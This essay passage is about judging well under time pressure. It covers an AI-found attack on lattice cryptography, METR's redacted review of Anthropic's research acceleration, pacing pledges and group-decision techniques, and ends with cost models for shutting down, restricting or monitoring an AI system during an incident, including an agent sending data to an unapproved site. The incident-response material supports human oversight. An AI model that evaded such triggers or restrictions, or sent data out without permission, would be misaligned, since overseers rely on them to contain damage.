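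The negotiators were less isolated than OpenAI's board, since they had advisers and telephones, and lobbyists had been pressing them for months. But outsiders could not comment on the compromises as they emerged, and officials spent the following weeks turning the deal into legal text. Fatigue raises the need for closure much as a deadline does, so a 22-hour sitting is a poor setting for weighing a new objection.

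The dates do not support blaming those nights for the law's later troubles. The rules that lawmakers have postponed, which cover high-risk systems, had been in the proposal since 2021. Companies were supposed to comply by following detailed technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 target for writing them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules from August 2026 until at least December 2027. The Commission also proposed dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The chapter on general-purpose models, which the negotiators settled in a hurry, began to apply on schedule in August 2025.

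A chapter that starts on time may still be badly designed, but the on-time start suggests that the main mistake was an optimistic timetable. Years of ordinary lawmaking had failed to correct that timetable, and another week of talks in December 2023 probably would not have changed it.

### Two weeks to assess an attack on encryption

In November 2026 a panel of cryptographers had to judge results that an AI model had found about lattice cryptography, which rests on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) depend on it to resist future quantum computers. ML-KEM is for exchanging secret keys, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures.

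The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which formed around this case, had 14 days to produce its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic sent the results to several members on November 16, and the group issued its assessment on November 30, the day Anthropic published the results. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview with a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, reports that Anthropic moved its publication date from November 25 to November 27 and then to November 30. The original date would have given the group nine days.

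Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's 21 members were serving in a personal capacity. The group's website did not explain how it chose what to review. An Anthropic employee drew attention to the website on social media before the group had published anything, then clarified that the group was independent of the company. By that weekend people were speculating that an AI had broken the encryption behind websites and bank payments. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes the irony that a body created to give calm advice fed the rumours simply by existing. Drake blamed accidental leaks from a review circle that was too large and used ordinary office chat software. A smaller circle would have leaked less but would also have had fewer people to spot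 a mistake.

The panel had the mathematics itself, whereas the analysts who judged Iraq's aluminium tubes lacked direct access to much of their evidence. But it did not have a full record of the search, so its assessment separates what members could check from what Anthropic told them. For example, the panel wrote that "Anthropic said it found no improvement" in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. The panel counted this as meaningful evidence of security for one family of lattices, though the strength of such evidence depends on how much effort went into the failed attacks. The panel urged AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had spent.

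The main result is an attack whose cost grows much more slowly than expected as the problem gets larger. In simplified form, the cost is

n^(c·log₂ n) = 2^(c·(log₂ n)²)

where n is the size of each structured block in the system and c depends on the number of blocks and the details of the method. Both standards use n = 256, so log₂ n is 8 and the cost is 2^(64c). CIRG estimated that the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, even against the smallest versions of the standards. In this simplified formula, that puts c above about 16. If someone found a way to cut c to 2, the cost would fall to 2¹²⁸, which would worry cryptographers a good deal. The attack is harmless for now because of the constant, and constants are what later researchers tend to improve. According to Drake, Anthropic's own estimate had already fallen from about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ before publication.

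This explains the panel's careful wording. It wrote that the attack falls far short of threatening the standards "at present", that it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, and that the key question is whether they will make real systems easier to break. It gave no probability for that, so nobody can score its calibration. Given its doubts, it advised users to choose the highest security level that is practical for them, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and keep moving to post-quantum encryption.

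Several members work on lattice cryptography, so they had some reason to want it to survive. Their advice that NIST should standardise rival designs, even less efficient ones, runs against that interest and makes their reassurance more credible. The group also used AI models, which it did not name, to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. If these were Anthropic's models, the reviewers may have shared some blind spots with the system whose work they were reviewing.

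NIST (2026) responded on December 3, three days after publication. It said that it had assessed the research and "remains confident in the security" of its post-quantum standards, and it told organisations to move to them faster. NIST and the panel agree about the standards' current security, but NIST's statement of confidence did not include the words "at present" or a warning that the attack may improve. NIST wrote the standards, so it had more to lose by expressing doubt, though readers deciding what to install may also have wanted a plain answer.

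Neither statement covered the more serious news. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, report that US security agencies said on December 2 that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's stated confidence appears to concern only the published lattice papers, and that its statement names no affected algorithms. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the secret weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results.

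The panel had answered its assigned question well, but the public was worried about a broader one. On December 3, Knodel concluded from the assessment that there was plenty of time to move to post-quantum encryption. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the hidden weaknesses, announced that they were bringing their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

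### A redacted verdict on the pace of research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had much more time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026, with about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

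METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its best measurement, from a combined benchmark score, was a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but stressed how unsure it was of that figure.

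Readers had to take much of this on trust. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would also show others how to do it. But the agreement let the company under review decide what the public could check.

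METR handled the redactions better than the officials who prepared the public paper on Iraq's weapons in 2002, who left out much of the dissent without telling readers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. Fresh readers are most useful for evidence this ambiguous, but the redactions prevent them from seeing it.

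In the public version of an earlier document, Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that a factor above two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

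The answer could also depend on which causes are counted. Treating METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true speed-up exceeds two. But that speed-up includes every cause, and if AI is responsible for 80% of the 0.9 gain above 1, AI alone produces a speed-up of about 1.7.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Outside review may have contributed to that decision, but so could the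 company's own newer data.

Others reported METR's finding less cautiously than METR did. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) stated without qualification that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, kept the range of 1.3 to 3 but took the result to mean that AI systems might be less than a year from improving themselves without human help. Neither ABC News nor Mowshowitz could examine the evidence needed to test these readings.

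### Adding time on purpose

Some groups give themselves more time than their rivals take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic, which he runs, must slow down enough to build AI safely, though he considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. The main measure, according to a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), was to delay pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy) and improve the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress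 by January.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused general release of new frontier models. It had previously held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*.

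The new steps postpone dangerous AI only briefly. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled them in a response to Amodei. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks, because research continues in the meantime and the model that Anthropic eventually trains can benefit from the extra ideas. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low.

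The 14-day wait does more, if Anthropic applies it to every new model. The forecasters estimate that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, would lengthen those delays to about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All these estimates are uncertain, and the forecasters favour a much longer pause. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is blunter and calls the 14-day offer inadequate.

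A delay can do more than postpone dangerous systems, however. Six weeks could be worthwhile if engineers fix a security hole through which someone would have stolen the weights, even if the most dangerous systems arrive on almost the same date. The value of a delay depends on how people use it. The CIA had months after October 2002 to reconsider its conclusion about the aluminium tubes, and kept it. Anthropic has set a purpose for its delay, but it alone will judge in January whether it has achieved enough, and Amodei says rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

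### The case for haste

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that still applies. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. A rule written slowly and carefully may therefore govern a technology that no longer matters.

The EU AI Act is an example of the risks of both haste and delay. If lawmakers had adopted the 2021 proposal quickly, the Act would have had no chapter on general-purpose models, because hardly anyone foresaw ChatGPT. But the proposal's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, more than six and a half years after the Commission wrote them.

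Expert review can fall behind in the same way. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that a risk report Anthropic had issued in February did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its review of the August report on November 5, 113 days after the July date to which its verdict on the models applies. If progress has doubled in speed, those 113 days brought as much progress as more than seven months at the older pace. Even a flawless assessment of July's models has limited value for decisions about the models available in November.

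Whether lawmakers should act quickly depends on how much harm a bad rule would do. Suppose that a technology will matter for another 36 months, and that lawmakers can pass a rule in six months with a 70% chance of getting it right, or in 24 months with a 90% chance. If each month under a good rule counts as +1, each month under a bad rule as −1 and each month without a rule as 0, the faster option has the higher expected score, 12 against 9.6. If bad rules do twice as much harm as good rules do good, so that each month under a bad rule counts as −2, the slower option scores higher, 8.4 against 3.

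| | Quick rule (30 months in force) | Slow rule (12 months in force) |
|---|---|---|
| A bad month costs 1 | 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 30 = 12 | 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 12 = 9.6 |
| A bad month costs 2 | 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 60 = 3 | 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 24 = 8.4 |
| A bad month costs 2, but lawmakers fix a bad rule after 6 months | 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × (24 − 12) = 24.6 | 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (6 − 12) = 10.2 |

The probabilities are invented, but many other values give the same pattern. Deciding quickly makes sense when somebody can correct mistakes soon, but not when the mistakes are serious and permanent.

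Correcting a decision can also do harm. OpenAI reversed its board's decision to fire Altman in five days, but most of the directors who had raised concerns about him lost their seats. Replacing encryption across the internet is harder to undo, and Soghoian expects a rushed replacement to cost far more than a planned one and thinks it might knock important systems offline. The companies that know about the secret weaknesses have judged that risk worth taking for their own systems. Everyone else has to decide how fast to move without that information.

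## Procedures for judging well when time is short

A group that cannot get more time can still change how it uses the time it has. Researchers and intelligence agencies have tried many procedures for this. Most take only a few minutes, but some of the best known have done badly in tests.

Structure alone does not make groups perform better. *A comparison of the performance of structured and unstructured groups* describes groups of three solving logic problems under no, low or high time pressure. The structured groups did no better than the unstructured ones, and both did worse than the best of three people working alone. But members of these groups had no separate facts to pool, so procedures may help more when team members know different things.

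| Procedure | What the group does | Minutes in the meeting | Support | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private first estimates | Everyone writes an answer before anyone speaks | 5–10 | Averaging cancels separate errors | Everyone may share one error |
| List of who knows what | Everyone learns each member's speciality | None if ready beforehand | Groups discuss unshared facts more | Too few members may know the list |
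| Appointed critic | One member argues against the favoured option | About 10 | Better choices in a hidden-profile test | More ill feeling; weaker than real dissent |
| Real dissenter | Someone who disagrees explains why | About 10 extra | 26% correct, against 7% | No benefit in a 1985 test |
| Premortem | Members imagine that the plan failed and write down why | 10–20 | Engineers found more good risks | Less confidence, but no change in action |
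| Evidence grid | Members compare every fact with every explanation | 2–20 | 80% correct, against 60%, after misleading early reports | The agencies' version did not improve accuracy |
| Named outside reader | Someone outside the group looks for gaps | About 15 | Indirect only | No direct test |
| Pre-agreed triggers | Members settle beforehand which event leads to which action | None | Better-informed decisions | Mostly one team's research |
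| Rehearsal | Members practise on invented incidents | None; about 60 beforehand | Scores rose from 43% to 68% with practice | Few results from real emergencies |

The ten extra minutes for real dissent come from an experiment. Most of the other times are practitioners' advice or rough estimates.

### Writing before talking

Groups can settle a question without discussing it. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes groups of three choosing among four job candidates. In one group, the members stated their preferences, found that they agreed, and made their choice without mentioning any facts.

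Before discussion, each member takes a few minutes to write down an estimate and the facts behind it, and the chair collects the notes. Medvec, Berger and colleagues (2004), in *Is a Meeting Worth the Time?*, recommend gathering information privately within a meeting because it brings out facts that only one person holds and facts that contradict the favoured option. The psychologist Norman Maier told groups not to propose solutions until they had discussed the problem thoroughly. *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*, a passage from a textbook by Robyn Dawes, explains that people become attached to the solutions they suggest.

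Private estimates also give the chair numbers to combine. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British analysts 12 clues about a man and asked how likely he was to belong to each of four invented tribes. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but those from analysts who could use any method totaled 154% on average.

The researchers corrected each analyst's answers by making the smallest change that brought the total to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each loses five points. This cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 corrected answers brought the reduction to 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people, so a team of five is large enough. But averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so much of that gain came from smoothing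 out extreme answers.

Averaging members' judgments cannot reveal a fact that nobody has mentioned. *Process gains in group decision making* concludes that the main problem in hidden-profile discussions is that groups share too little information.

### Knowing who knows what

A group can list each member's speciality so that the others know whom to ask. Stasser (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, tested a similar idea by giving people expert roles before they discussed a murder mystery in groups of three. According to Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, the roles helped bring out unshared information, much as underlining did on Bowman's fact sheets.

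The whole team, not just the chair, needs the list of who has which expertise. In an experiment reported by Social Science Space (2013), one member of each group had more information than the others, and the researchers varied how many members knew who it was. Groups where most members knew discussed unique information much more thoroughly than groups where half or fewer did. So in a team of five, at least three people should know who the expert is.

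A team can write the list long before an emergency. For AI incidents, it should also include outsiders, such as a contact at each organisation whose systems an agent can reach. OpenAI lacked such a contact after the Medicare breach.

### An appointed critic or a real dissenter

An appointed critic, or devil's advocate, argues against the group's favoured option regardless of their own opinion. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with an appointed critic made better hidden-profile decisions than groups that discussed freely. The groups with a critic also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

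Real disagreement seems to work better than an appointed critic. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002, *Productive conflict in group decision making*) found that it did more to stop groups from looking only for information that supported the option they favoured.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere and assigned dissent using identical arguments. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives her account of the experiment, in which participants discussed a compensation case with people whose messages the researchers had written in advance. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, and others knew the experimenter had assigned the role. The assigned critic mostly led participants to think of more support for their original view. But the experiment measured participants' thoughts, not the accuracy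 of a live group.

In the 2006 hiring experiment, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the right candidate when all three members began by preferring the same wrong one. When members disagreed but were all wrong, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose correctly. When members disagreed and one already favoured the right candidate, 26 of 42 groups (62%) did. A dissenter can therefore help even when mistaken, because the others have to explain their preferences.

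Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the others. The researchers traced much of the benefit of disagreement to fuller discussion, so a strict deadline could remove that benefit. Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in 1985, when 12% of divided groups and 24% of united ones chose correctly, but their attempt to create disagreement worked poorly.

Private estimates show who sincerely disagrees, so the chair can ask the person furthest from the median to speak first, before the deadline makes the others impatient. If everyone agrees, the chair can fall back on appointing a critic, though nobody can disagree sincerely on command. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth prefers the practice of an investment firm whose staff spend several days writing a case against each purchase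 they have decided on, but an incident team doesn't have that much time.

AI could take on part of the critic's job. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose among three job candidates in an online chat. In two thirds of the groups, a program built on GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for another candidate when agreement came too quickly. The program had no access to the right answer. Of the groups with the program, 56.5% chose correctly, compared with 32.6% of those without it.

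The program did all three jobs, so the experiment cannot show how much the criticism contributed. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The program made unanimous votes more common, so some of the gain may have come from persuading the last member who disagreed.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a technique devised by psychologist Gary Klein, the leader announces that the plan has failed disastrously. Each member writes down why, they take turns reading their reasons aloud, and the group then improves the plan. Sookocheff's *The Premortem* allows five to ten minutes for the writing. In one of Klein's examples, which Collins retells in *The premortem*, a previously quiet member of a military project pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field.

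Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins checked the 1989 study Klein cited and found that people had produced about 30% more reasons, but that nobody had assessed whether the reasons were any good.

Later tests did assess quality. Collins describes a 2016 experiment in which teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that expert judges rated both creative and plausible, and they were better at spotting the serious risks that people had missed in the real project. *Premortem light* reports that a shorter version gave teams better plans and fewer errors in a series of challenges, without taking more time overall.

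Gandhi (2021) is more sceptical in *Problems with Premortems*. Across four studies with 2,345 people, on tasks such as predicting basketball results and setting themselves health goals, premortems lowered confidence. But people also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck, and did no more to improve their results. Lower confidence is not always an improvement, since the Canadian intelligence analysts were already underconfident. An incident team could make members less likely to blame outside causes by requiring each of them to name at least one cause that the team controls.

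Each member can write a premortem alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 43 students to evaluate a university's plan for dealing with a possible security breach, and found that working in groups lowered confidence no more than working alone.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that in government, news of a premortem may leak and weaken support for a strategy, or participants may use the exercise to water the plan down. They have therefore held premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without written records. This makes it easier to be frank, but nobody can check later which warnings the group heard.

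### Grids of evidence

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step methods that intelligence agencies use to guard against bias. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, a 2004 law required American agencies to use them. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which an analyst draws a grid with explanations along the top and evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation.

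Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has an odd scoring method that counts only the evidence against each explanation. If four facts strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, while explanation B has one weak fact for it and one weak fact against it, ACH ranks B as more likely.

In an experiment by Mandel and colleagues, half of the 50 analysts had just learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and used it to judge a man's tribe from clues. They were much better at recognising which clues were useful than the other analysts, who used any method they liked, but their probabilities were no more accurate. Their average error was 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

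A simpler grid did better in an experiment reported in *Supporting Decision Making by a Critical Thinking Tool* (Schraagen, Eikelboom and Te Brake, 2005). Sixty people, mostly students, read 13 messages about an explosion in a tunnel and decided whether it was an accident, an attack by Al Qaeda or an attack by anti-globalists. When the early messages pointed to the wrong cause, people who used the grid to mark how well each message fitted each cause answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people who only read the messages. Listing the three causes without marking the messages brought no improvement.

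The grid increased the average decision time from 102 to 191 seconds. When the messages came in random order, it made no reliable difference. It is therefore mainly useful when the first reports may mislead, as they often do in emergencies. The participants worked alone, but a team could assign one member to fill in the grid.

### An outside reader

A named outside reader is someone the team chooses in advance to read the evidence during an incident and look for what is missing. The officials who wrote the Iraq estimate skipped this step to save time. No published experiment seems to have tested this procedure under a deadline.

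*Group composition and decision making* compared groups of three acquaintances, two acquaintances and a stranger, and three strangers in solving a murder mystery. When each member held different clues, the groups of acquaintances and the groups with one stranger were the most successful. This suggests that one newcomer need not stop people from sharing what they know. The evidence is indirect, because the stranger took part in the whole discussion, while an outside reader would join for only a few minutes.

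The reader should see the raw evidence before the team's conclusion, or they may just repeat that conclusion. An AI system could give a quick extra opinion, but it is a poor substitute for the reader if team members have already consulted the same model.

### Triggers and rehearsal

A pre-agreed trigger links an event to an action. For example, if an agent sends data to a site that is not on its approved list, the engineer on duty cuts the agent's web access and phones the site's owner within an hour. The team makes the hard choice in advance, so during the incident it only has to recognise the event.

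Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions, or if-then plans. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2015), in *A Self-regulation Perspective on Hidden-profile Problems*, found that if-then plans to review information improved groups' decisions. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2020) report that teams with shared plans made better-informed decisions under strong social pressure. Their early results suggest that a simple plan helps about as much as giving the team a leader. But most of this evidence comes from the same few researchers, and none of it concerns AI incidents.

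A team can also use a trigger as a cue to stop and think. Doerflinger (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, proposed this for situations in which people cannot predict what information they will have. It suits AI incidents well, because an automatic trigger will sometimes shut a system down for a trivial fault.

Rehearsal shows whether people can use their triggers. Datta, in *From Tabletop to Reality*, writes that executives in cyber exercises often do not know who may declare a crisis, and hesitate because their information is incomplete. Datta gives no numbers, and the observations come from an organisation that runs such exercises. The tunnel experiment is better evidence that practice helps, since correct answers rose from 43% in the first two scenarios to 68% in the last two. But all six scenarios had the same three possible causes, and a real incident may have a cause that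 nobody has rehearsed.

### When to wait

According to Schraagen and colleagues, skilled decision-makers use a "quick test" to decide whether to think longer. They take more time if the situation is unfamiliar, a mistake would be serious and the delay is acceptable. A team can put rough numbers on the last two.

Suppose that an alarm about an AI system has a 0.3 chance of being real and that a needless shutdown costs 20. If the alarm is real, the system does damage of h per hour until somebody stops it. Two hours of checking will settle the matter. The unit could be $10,000, or anything else that measures both kinds of harm. If the alarm is real, the team will have to shut the system down either way, so the cost of a necessary shutdown drops out. The average costs are:

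- **Shutting down now:** 0.7 × 20 = 14
- **Waiting for the check:** 0.3 × 2h = 0.6h

Waiting is better if h is below about 23. If the check takes only half an hour, the loss from waiting is 0.15h, and waiting is better if h is below about 93. This is a reason to spend money on good logs before an incident.

The team may also be able to restrict the system without shutting it down, for example by cutting an agent's web access while people continue to use it for other work. Suppose two hours of restriction cause a loss of 2 if the alarm is false, and prevent 80% of the damage if it is real. The average loss is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 × 0.2h, or 1.4 + 0.12h.

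| Damage per hour (h) | Shut down now | Wait | Restrict while checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 14 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 14 | 30 | 7.4 |
| 200 | 14 | 120 | 25.4 |

Restricting has the lowest expected loss when h is between about 3 and 105. This wide range is useful because nobody knows h very well early in an incident. A team that thinks h is between 1 and 50 can expect to lose at most 7.4 by restricting, compared with up to 14 by shutting down or 30 by waiting.

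Checks also make mistakes. Suppose that the check misses one real incident in ten and wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten, and that a missed incident continues for another 24 hours. Waiting without a restriction now has three costs:

- **Damage during the check:** 0.3 × 2h = 0.6h
- **Damage from a missed incident:** 0.3 × 0.1 × 24h = 0.72h
- **A needless shutdown after a wrong result:** 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4

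Waiting is then better than shutting down only if h is below about 9.5. A mistaken all-clear accounts for more of the expected damage than the two-hour delay does. After an all-clear, there is still about a one in 22 chance that the incident is real. A second check that catches any missed incident after six hours instead of 24 raises the limit on h to about 16.

### Two hours for a team of five

A team that has already agreed on its triggers, listed who knows what and chosen an outside reader could follow the two-hour schedule below. If the check finds serious damage at any point, the team should shut the system down without finishing the schedule.

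| Time | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:05 | Restrict the system as the trigger requires, and call the outside reader | Restricting is cheapest for a wide range of damage; if-then plans helped teams decide |
| 0:05–0:15 | Each member privately writes down how likely each explanation is, and any facts the others may lack | Averaging two or three corrected estimates removed much of the analysts' error |
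| 0:15–0:30 | Members read out their facts, with specialists leading on their own subjects, and give no opinions yet | Groups solved hidden profiles more often when they exchanged facts before preferences |
| 0:30–1:10 | Three members check the logs, one calls the people affected and one fills in the grid | The grid helped when early reports misled |
| 1:10–1:25 | The chair shows the private estimates, and the member furthest from the median speaks first | Real disagreement improved choices; scouts resented dissent less when it came early |
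| 1:25–1:35 | The outside reader, who has seen the raw evidence, names what is missing | Indirect only |
| 1:35–1:45 | Members hold a premortem on the leading option, writing for five minutes and sharing for five | Engineers found more good risks |
| 1:45–1:50 | Everyone makes a new private estimate, and the chair takes the median | In an online guessing game, most of the gain came from the first exchange |
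| 1:50–2:00 | The person in charge decides, records any dissent, warns the people affected and sets a time to reopen the decision | Groups tend to keep an answer once they have it |

Nobody has tested the whole schedule, and the steps may help less in combination than they did separately. Companies could test it with planted incidents, with half the teams following the schedule and the rest working as usual. Teams should not wait for the final decision to call the people affected.

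The last step guards against what Kruglanski and Webster call freezing. Review meetings are easy to put off, so the team should schedule them before it disperses. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2012) report that if-then plans improved groups' performance in tasks that tempt people to persist with a failing course of action.

For an AI incident, the first review could come six hours after the decision, and the second on a fixed date a week later. An all-clear needs a review as much as a shutdown does. The record of the decision should list the facts that would change it, and someone who did not make the decision should lead each review. The reviewers can ask what they would decide if the alarm had just come in.
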